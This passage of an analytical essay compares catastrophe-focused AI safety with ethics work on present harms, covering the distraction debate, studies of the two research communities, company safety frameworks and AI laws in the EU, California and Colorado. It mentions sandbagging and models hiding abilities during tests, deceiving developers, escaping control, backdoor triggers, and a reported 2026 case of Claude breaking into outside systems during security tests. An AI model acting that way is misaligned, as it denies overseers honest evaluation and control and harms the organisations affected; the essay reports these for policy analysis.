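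This is a good objection to prioritising extinction risk for the sake of enormous future populations, but it is much weaker against Shulman and Thornley's case, which is based on people alive today. Müller and Spielkamp go too far when they treat the two kinds of work as structurally opposed as long as the longtermist framework dominates.

Large grants for AI safety include $336 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement. Whether such grants take money from work on present harms depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. A donor who became interested in AI because of extinction might otherwise have given the money to malaria programs, in which case fairness researchers lost nothing. Displacement is much more likely when resources are fixed, as with a government's budget for AI research or the staff of a company's safety team.

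Müller and Spielkamp also suggest why companies might like talking about extinction. If AI stays under control, the warnings do them no harm, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. That may explain why executives are comfortable signing statements about extinction, though they would have much less reason to be comfortable with a rule that stopped them from training their next model.

### Legislators' time

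Distraction is easiest to imagine among legislators, who have a fixed number of working days. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords considered apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, though it accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. The article adds that the priorities of rich countries may be a poor guide to harms elsewhere, such as political misinformation in Kenya.

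Müller and Spielkamp point to the influence of funders. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with the US senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is evidence of access, but to show distraction, Müller and Spielkamp would also need to show that the senators neglected something they would otherwise have dealt with.

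Politicians' interest in extinction has also risen and fallen. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that safety was a focus of the international AI conferences of 2023 and 2024, but that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025. Brookings approved of the change on the grounds that resources were limited and other risks were more urgent. The change provides a natural test, because if extinction had been taking time away from present harms, legislators should have done more about those harms once they lost interest in extinction.

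Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote one of the first objections to the extinction statement in 2023, has since said that he was wrong to argue that attention to extinction would distract from present harms. He thinks this has not happened, either in individual opinion or in the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, campaigners for AI ethics and for AI safety have often benefited from each other's work since 2023, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

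### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

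Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, replied the next day in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted that people at these companies sincerely hold such beliefs. But he thinks a decade of warnings has mainly made the companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more whenever somebody announces that AI will kill us all. He regards that concentration of power as a serious danger in itself.

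This claim resembles the one about hype that Swoboda and colleagues examined, and Marcus offers no measurement to support it. Investors may simply expect AI products to make money. Still, the release of ChatGPT in 2022 can't explain what investors did four years later, so Swoboda and colleagues' reply would need new evidence too. One could compare investment before and after each prominent warning, although products released at the same time would make the comparison difficult.

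In October the science writer Philip Ball complained in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that journalists covering the story had assumed the people who make a technology must know best, and so had let the industry set the terms of the debate. He has a point about expertise, because training a language model doesn't teach anyone how governments, armies or ordinary people would respond to a hostile AI. But knowing who benefits from a claim doesn't settle whether it is true, and Coxon was accusing the industry of recklessness. Ball replies that the industry has come to believe its own myth. That may be so, but then the way to respond to the industry is to examine its reasons.

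Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made the distraction argument most directly. He told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that this worry was crowding out "1,000 other things". He is particularly worried about jobs, and wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

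The interview is a small counterexample, since a question about extinction gave him the chance to talk about jobs. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also notes that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream topic. They probably won't forget those concerns because of Coxon. Mollick's worry is more plausible for Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders was convening senators for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Senators who attend have less time for employment policy, unless the alarm persuades the Senate to spend more time on AI overall.

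### The reverse complaint

People who fear extinction from AI make a similar complaint about their critics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has said that smaller modern issues derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. Some who share his fears also blame AI ethics campaigns for making "safety" an unwelcome word in the Trump administration, though their evidence is mostly anecdotal.

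In their reply to Nature's 2023 editorial, Price and Connelly accuse the journal of a serious failure of judgement for not considering the consequences of being wrong. Discussing an imaginary danger would waste some time and money, whereas ignoring a real one could kill everyone. *Big bang, low bar* makes the same complaint about a Washington Post article that called AI extinction "a purely hypothetical risk".

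The difference in how much harm each mistake could do is a good reason not to dismiss extinction on weak grounds. But it doesn't show how much attention extinction should get, and mistakes about present harms can also badly hurt the victims. Nor does it show that emphasising present harms causes people to dismiss larger ones. Mollick and AlgorithmWatch emphasise present harms and still take the larger risk seriously. Marcus does dismiss the prediction of extinction, but his main reason is that nobody has convincingly explained how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human being. He could hold that view without caring about bias at all.

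Hoes and Gilardi test only whether attention to extinction distracts people from immediate harms, but anyone can use their published data to check the reverse. One of their groups read only about immediate harms. If that group rated extinction as less likely or less important than the control group did, this would be some evidence that attention to immediate harms distracts people from extinction.

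## How each framing shapes research

Researchers have limited time, so their view of what AI safety is for affects which problems they study. Three studies have looked for this effect in published papers. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) sorted 383 safety papers by the risks they address. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped who writes papers with whom. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared what safety and ethics researchers study and how much each group discusses the other.

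| | 383 papers | 6,442 papers | 3,555 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Two databases of published research, plus citations from 11 influential papers | 12 conferences | Two ethics conferences; for safety, the 383-paper collection plus work by 35 labs and individuals |
| Period | Up to 1 November 2023 | 2020 to 2025 | Up to 9 July 2025 |
| Main result | Noisy or unusual data is the most common concern | 83.1% of collaborations stay on one side | 95.4% of papers barely engage with the other field |
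| Main omissions | Online forums, most preprints | Preprints, journals, forums | Forums, ethics papers published elsewhere |

The collections overlap, so these three results are not independent evidence of a divide. They also compare "safety" with "ethics", which only roughly matches the catastrophe-centred and inclusive views, since a safety researcher may work on a problem as small as a misread road sign.

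### The risks that safety papers address

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and a term for some stage in a system's life, such as training. They discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, showed no clear concern with making it safe, or applied only to one narrow field. They sorted the rest into eight types of risk, which run from the most common to the least:

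- noise and outliers, where corrupted or unusual data causes errors
- lack of monitoring, where people can't tell what a system is doing or why
- system misspecification, where developers misunderstand what the system is supposed to do
- lack of control enforcement, where a system's goals depart from what people want
- unsafe exploration, where a system does damage while learning by trial and error
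- adversarial attacks, where someone designs inputs to fool the system
- non-stationary distributions, where the world changes after training
- undesirable behaviour, such as a system tampering with its own reward

The few papers that deal directly with existential risk are in the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research is much broader than its association with extinction suggests, and that it resembles older work on the safety of aircraft and power stations.

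The search terms helped produce this ranking. Someone who teaches a classifier to tolerate mislabelled photographs will probably call her method "robust", whether or not she considers herself an AI safety researcher. The search had no equivalent term for papers about catastrophe, and it left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss existential risk at length. It also ended less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, before most research on chatbots had reached journals.

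The sample also undercounts research on harms from narrow systems. A study of one hospital's scoring model could be excluded for not applying beyond a single field, even though someone with the inclusive view might want to fund it. The review is therefore good evidence that a great deal of published safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but not of what share of the whole field such research makes up.

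### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 conference papers. They kept those containing any of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. Among the 6,442 papers that remained, 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9% both.

Among authors with at least two papers, 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety researcher were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. Overall, 83.1% of collaborations were within one group. This is higher than either group's figure because a collaboration between the groups lowers both groups' percentages but counts only once in the total. For every 100 collaborations between the groups, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591, or 83.1%, were within one group.

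This calculation has no category for people who work on both, although 51% of the authors matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned each of them to one side, so their statement that four in five collaborations are between people *exclusively* focused on safety or ethics is too strong.

The method itself also produces part of the result. It labels authors by their papers and uses the same papers to link co-authors, so writing a safety paper together pushes both people towards the safety label. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but that doesn't remove the circularity. A better test would label people by their early papers and then see whom they wrote with later.

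Other results make the divide look smaller. A chain of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each side, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. For pairs of ethics researchers, the figure was only 15.0%. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers, perhaps because they come from many disciplines.

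Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the two fields depends on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. When field labels were assigned at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of that dependence therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect almost everyone, rather than from hostility between the fields.

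### What the two fields have in common

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead defined ethics research by where it appeared, counting everything from two conferences, FAccT and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. One odd result is that their ethics papers include one on the philosophy of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, even though Roytburg and Miller had put that term on their list of safety keywords.

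A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Papers scoring below 3 on both counted as "disengaged". All but 163 of the 3,536 papers with full text available fell into this group. Of those 163, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without much argument, 59 tried to connect them critically, and 32 attacked the other side. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to attack.

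The researchers checked 272 of the scores themselves. Their agreement with the model was modest at first (0.48 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where those reasons persuaded them, so the second comparison is a weaker check than it looks. The main result would hold even if the model had made many errors. If it had missed half of the engaged papers, more than 90% of the papers would still be disengaged.

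"Disengagement" is a harsh name for this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but they apply the label to any paper that doesn't mention them. The small number of attacks is perhaps more interesting, given how much the two communities are supposed to despise each other. They may attack each other mostly on social media, which the study didn't cover.

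Both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, how well models work when the world changes, how people misuse them, and how to teach them human values. Only the ethics papers discussed racial disparity, facial recognition, and people's ability to appeal against automated decisions in much depth, while catastrophic risk, hidden triggers planted in models, and AI systems that improve themselves came up only in the safety papers.

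Safety and ethics researchers can share a problem but do different research. A safety researcher may examine a model's internal workings to find out whether it is deceiving its developers. An ethics researcher may want to tell a rejected applicant what she could change to get the job. Both would call their work a problem of explanation, but a perfect answer to one question might be useless for the other.

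### From a severe harm to a research plan

Google DeepMind's research plan shows how a framing can narrow a list of problems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) starts from harm large enough to significantly damage humanity. Developers have to prepare for such harm before it happens, so they have to study abilities that models may not yet have. The researchers also find it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour methods that developers could quickly add to existing training methods.

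They then divide the causes of harm into four:

| Cause | What happens | Covered by the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI to do harm | Yes |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend | Yes |
| Mistakes | The AI does harm without realising it | No |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact badly, and no single one is at fault | No |

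Shah and colleagues' example of a mistake is an AI that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They leave mistakes out because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, already works well against them. They add that severe harm from human mistakes is extremely rare, though they admit this is partly because their definition of "severe" is so demanding.

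That is reasonable for a company that controls how it releases its own model, but less reassuring when a state connects an AI to its missile warning system, where a false alarm would count as a mistake. Shah and colleagues recommend keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, but the developer may not be able to decide where its AI is used.

The plan leaves out structural risks for a different reason. Addressing them often requires new institutions, which an AI developer can't create alone. This group would include Kasirzadeh's accumulative collapse, the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and a much worse version of the 2010 flash crash. The plan therefore excludes some possible catastrophes because a developer couldn't prevent them alone, not because they are too small. A company can sensibly divide up the work this way, but if the whole field copied its plan,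 nobody would work on these risks. Among the 163 papers that engaged across the two fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six on how a group of AI systems could be dangerous even if each one was safe.

### How bad a harm has to be

AI companies also publish rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic gave almost the same figures as examples of catastrophe when it introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and has revised that policy several times since.

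For OpenAI to track a risk closely, the harm must be large and have a plausible way of happening, and the ability that would cause it must be measurable. The harm must also be one that the tools of about 2021 could not cause, and it must be either immediate or beyond repair once it starts. Three kinds of ability met these tests: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't qualify for its revised framework, and handles it instead through other policies and investigations of misuse. It also studies emotional well-being and bias outside the framework. Fortune (2025) reports that some experts praised the framework's clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns.

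A year later, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers risks that include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The first framework's thresholds were at least 20 times higher for deaths and more than 100 times higher for money. Harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, is now one of four categories of risk. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and manipulation is the only category for which it sets no levels of danger. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

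Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes "severe" from "significant" harm without giving figures for either, so it is hard for outsiders to tell when Google has exceeded its own limit. It also includes an exploratory threshold for manipulation, which a model would reach if it could cause severe harm by systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

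| | Size of harm | Manipulation | Users' mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Left to other policies | Studied elsewhere |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Included, without levels of danger | Not one of the four categories |
| Google, April 2026 | "Severe" or "significant", without figures | Exploratory threshold | Not mentioned |

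Google's threshold concerns people who misuse a model to manipulate others. A lonely teenager becoming dependent on a chatbot without anyone intending it is a different problem. Google says its other safety practices cover risks outside the framework. OpenAI also does such work outside its framework. The news list on its *Safety* page includes a community safety report and new protections for teenagers from October 2026. The frameworks therefore don't show that these companies ignore mental health.

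Whether a framework covers a risk still makes a practical difference. OpenAI has promised not to release a model that reaches a "High" threshold without adequate safeguards. The next level, "Critical", requires safeguards even during development. In August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that its model Astra might reach that level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* sets out plans for more secure research environments, wider monitoring of models' reasoning and more alignment research. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

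On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold for hacking. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold had thus led the company to spend a good deal of computing power on preventing hacking. Work on harms without a threshold has to compete for resources in some other way.

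### One chatbot, two teams

Suppose a company asks two teams to assess the same general-purpose chatbot. One team holds the catastrophe-centred view and the other the inclusive view.

| Question | Catastrophe-centred team | Inclusive team |
|---|---|---|
| Could it help a novice make a pathogen? | Tests this first | Tests this too |
| Could it break into a power company's computers? | Tests this first | Tests this too |
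| Does it hide its abilities during tests? | Tests this first | Tests this if it could distort other results |
| Can users get round its refusals? | Tests requests about weapons and hacking | Adds fraud, abuse and self-harm |
| Can it change people's beliefs? | Looks for effects on a very large scale | Also looks for harm to individual users |
| How often is its medical advice wrong? | Leaves this out | Tests this |
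| Are its answers worse for speakers of some dialects? | Leaves this out | Tests this |
| Do heavy users become more isolated? | Leaves this out | Follows users over time |

The inclusive team has a longer list of tests but may not have a larger budget. If it gave each test a tenth of the effort, it might do all of them badly, so it would have to rank them by how much harm each might prevent.

Even where the lists overlap, the teams might be testing different things. For its most serious risks, OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, and gives it the best available tools, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. Someone who wants to know whether the chatbot gives good advice to a worried parent needs to test the version parents use, with its refusals in place.

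Manipulation is one of the better candidates for a shared test. Google DeepMind (2026) recorded people's attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two groups with an AI model, one of which involved explicit steering. Afterwards it measured their attitudes and behaviour again. It tested whether manipulation worked and how readily the model attempted it. One team could use such an experiment to estimate the danger to an election, and the other the danger to a person deciding whether to take her medicine.

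The catastrophe-centred team could miss a large harm that happens to one person at a time. Suppose the chatbot has 100 million users and causes one additional suicide a year per million users. That is 100 deaths a year, which is more than 50, but they don't happen in a single incident. At 20 times that rate, the chatbot would cause 2,000 deaths a year, which would match OpenAI's figure for severe harm. OpenAI might still not track the risk, because the deaths would accumulate slowly and the company could change the chatbot after noticing them.

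The inclusive team could miss a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone, especially if it relied on complaints and records of past conversations. Suppose it reads 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no request for help with a weapon. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000. If the chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, that could mean up to about 3,000 such requests daily. Reading ordinary conversations is also a poor way to discover what the chatbot could do for a skilled attacker, because the sample may not include any conversations with one.

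Either team could avoid its omission without changing its view. A catastrophe-centred team could count deaths over a year instead of in one incident, and an inclusive team could test for dangerous abilities before anybody uses them. But each would have to deliberately look beyond the evidence it normally collects.

### Who pays

Funding also shapes what researchers study. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. The topics included models that resist manipulated inputs and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a programme on AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, work and security. In 2019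 Amazon and the US National Science Foundation announced a three-year, $20 million programme on fairness in AI.

These figures don't support the claim that money goes only to people who worry about extinction, and they can't show which side receives more. One is a single funder's call for research proposals, and another is a joint pledge that will pay for many things besides research. AI companies' own spending may matter more than either, but companies rarely publish it in enough detail to separate work on catastrophes from work on other harms.

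Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that funding might be a main cause of conflict between the fields, but they didn't study it. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported their work, and Kasirzadeh is also affiliated with Google DeepMind. These ties don't discredit their results, but people who want to connect the two fields need funders too.

### Work that might serve both aims

People who want to end the dispute often suggest funding research that both sides can use, usually interpretability and robustness. Roytburg and Miller propose using mechanistic interpretability to check models for bias. They also suggest a benchmark that requires a model to resist attempts to bypass its refusals while treating different groups fairly.

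Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics and safety researchers both use autoencoders, which compress the information inside a model into a simpler form. Ethics researchers used them to look for bias, and safety researchers used them to find the concepts a model had learned. Both fields also need tools that measure the right thing. One safety paper they quote warns that a tool meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true might only be detecting whether the sentence contains a negation. A hospital that checks its model for racial bias could also be using a tool that measures something else.

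But very few researchers seem to be doing this shared work. None of the 59 papers that critically connected the two fields dealt with robustness against attacks, compared with about 20% of the papers that did not engage with the other field. Methods for making models more transparent were also rarer among the papers that did engage, though that difference could be due to chance. Papers that engage with both fields mostly discuss values and governance. It is reasonable to expect robustness methods to serve both aims, but researchers do not appear to have used them that way so far.

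Some safeguards work against each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. For example, a filter might remove a group's own discussion of the abuse it receives. They also cite a mathematical proof that making a model both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Funding robustness research therefore won't automatically help everyone, and someone has to check whom it disadvantages.

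Some research, by contrast, may help only one side. Which side a dataset audit helps depends on what the auditors look for in the data a model learned from. An audit that counts how many photographs show dark-skinned faces could make facial recognition fairer, but it would do nothing to stop an AI from seizing power. A different audit might look for measurements of dangerous viruses, which biosecurity researchers would like developers to leave out of training data.

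An inclusive team that studies advanced chatbots has good reason to fund tests for deceptive models, as a catastrophe-centred team does. OpenAI is studying "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use, because a model that did so could hide a dangerous ability. The same behaviour would ruin an ordinary fairness test. If a chatbot can recognise that someone is checking it for bias, and answers more carefully, its score is poor evidence of how it treats real users.

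A team has much less reason to test a narrow system for deliberate deception. A simple model that scores job applications cannot detect that it is being tested, so such a test would be a waste of money. Its developers would do better to check whether the past hiring decisions it learned from were fair. The more a team works on large language models, the more it can borrow from researchers who fear catastrophe, but a team that mainly studies hiring tools or medical scores will still need research of its own.

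## How each framing shapes law and public institutions

Any law on AI has to specify which systems it covers. Some rules cover systems based on uses that affect people, such as deciding who gets a job or a benefit. Others cover models based on their capability, regardless of how people use them.

Rules based on how a system is used suit the inclusive view fairly well, because they apply whether an employer rejects applicants with a small scoring model or a large chatbot. But they do little about people who ignore a system's approved uses, such as terrorists. Rules based on a system's capabilities suit people who fear catastrophe, because they put duties on the developer before release, when it can still test the model or withhold it.

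Capability is hard to measure, so legislators usually measure the computing that went into training. A common approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters), and *D* is the number of pieces of data it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion pieces of text, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

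A developer can work out this number before training starts, and a regulator can check it. Critics call such thresholds arbitrary. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, replies that governments already set other arbitrary limits, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour rather than 66. It also argues that sector-by-sector rules would fit the risks of the largest models badly, because those risks cut across sectors.

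The comparison with speed limits shows that a threshold can be useful without being exact, but it doesn't show that computing power is the right thing to measure. Speed itself makes a crash worse, whereas computing power is only correlated with dangerous abilities. That correlation is weak for narrow systems, since a small model trained on dangerous data may be more worrying than a much larger one trained on film reviews.

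### Both designs in one European law

The European Union's AI Act uses both designs. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by level of risk, according to *AI Act*, a European Parliamentary Research Service briefing updated in October 2026. The Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act became law in 2024. The EU has since amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

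| Rules | What triggers them | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Certain uses, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025, with two additions on 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Ability to do a wide range of tasks | 2 August 2025 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | "High-impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk uses | Decisions in listed areas, such as jobs and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
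| High-risk AI in regulated products | A safety role in a product such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

The two new bans concern intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The high-risk list includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Providers of these systems will have to check their training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Providers of models with systemic risk have to test them, try to break their safeguards, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Llama 3.1 would exceed the threshold for these duties.

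The duties for high-risk uses were originally due to start in August 2026, and those for products a year later. So the EU has postponed much of the law on narrow systems, while the rules on powerful models already apply, with fines possible since August 2026. A biased hiring tool is still subject to data-protection and discrimination law, but its provider has no duty under the high-risk rules until December 2027.

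The European Parliamentary Research Service gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay, so the delay doesn't show that European legislators cared more about catastrophe. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. Standards for high-risk uses have to work in schools, banks, hospitals and police stations. The most powerful models, by contrast, are made by few companies, and the Commission can refer them to a single code of practice.

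The amendments give companies more time before they must check for bias, but will also make checking easier. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

The Act's definition of systemic risk is more troubling for anyone worried about narrow systems. It covers serious effects on public health, safety, security or fundamental rights, but only if the risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". A narrow model therefore can't pose a systemic risk under the Act, even if it could help someone start a pandemic. A regulator using this definition would have to argue about how general a model was before addressing how severe its risks were.

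### California's veto and its second attempt

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

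Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered too few dangerous models. An online article with the same title as the bill quotes his warning that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that the bill covered too many harmless uses, because it would impose strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system.

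The evidence on biological design tools suggests that Newsom was right to worry about specialised models. But this was a better argument for adding a second rule than for rejecting the first. A law against dangerous lorries is still useful even if some vans are dangerous too. He also worried that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. That is possible, but having no rule doesn't make anyone safer from either kind of model.

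A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so it has the same gap he had criticised. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise concerns and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

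SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
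- escape the control of its developer or user

OpenAI's newer framework takes its figures from SB 53's definition. The law's threshold of fifty people is low compared with the several million deaths in Chin's definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53's other conditions exclude far more harms than the threshold does. A medical scoring model that caused 2,000 deaths a year would not count, because it isn't a frontier model, the deaths wouldn't happen in a single incident, and it does none of the three things the law lists.

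The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It includes loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that points to a materially higher catastrophic risk. When Claude broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests in 2026, nobody was reported hurt, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it disclosed. The law therefore probably didn't require a report, although outsiders learned more about how such models behave from these break-ins than from almost any other event that year.

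### Colorado's narrower law on decisions

Colorado instead began by regulating AI according to its use. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes the state's 2024 act as the first of its kind in the United States. The act covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing. It would have required companies that made or used such systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats groups of people. Governor Jared Polis signed the act despite "reservations".

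That act never took effect. The legislature postponed it to June 2026, and on 14 May Polis signed a replacement without the duty of care, as Ropes & Gray (2026) report. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI might delay it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* focuses on informing people about automated decisions that affect them. An employer that uses an automated score to help choose applicants must give notice. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played. The applicant can then correct false personal data and ask a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". That person must have the authority to overrule the system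 and must not simply accept its output.

These rights address one of the oldest complaints about hiring software, that rejected applicants never learn a machine was involved. Discrimination also remains illegal under older laws. The new act divides liability between a system's developer and its user according to fault, and voids contracts that would make one party pay for the other's discrimination. But companies no longer have a specific duty to look for discrimination in advance. An applicant can learn from her letter that a model scored her but not know whether it scores women lower, because finding that out requires data on many applicants.

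Although the act was written for narrow systems, its exclusions are wide enough to miss two of the best-documented cases of harm from them. It doesn't cover content moderation, search or product recommendations, so Facebook's ranking of posts would almost certainly fall outside it. It also exempts most health-care providers from its main duties except when they make employment decisions. They must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, but they have to explain a system's role, and how to request a correction or a human review, only when they use it to decide whether a patient qualifies for financial assistance. A Colorado hospital could therefore use the medical model that underestimated how ill Black patients were without giving them the explanation it would owe a job applicant.

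Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, based on an estimate that the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The estimate may be low because the act begins halfway through the budget year, but one part-time lawyer cannot examine many hiring systems.

### A ban on what a model could become

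In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most far-reaching capability rule proposed in Congress. Their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until the department has staff and clear rules.

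According to Stan, the bill counts a system as superintelligent if it outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people at "a broad range" of tasks. Under that wording, the bill would also have banned AI that only equalled people, which is close to most definitions of AGI.

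The bill also bans systems with "precursor" characteristics, which are traits that could lead to superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, counts six of these traits and points out that a system with any one of them would be banned. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The piece concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already have, because the sponsors have said that existing models can automate research.

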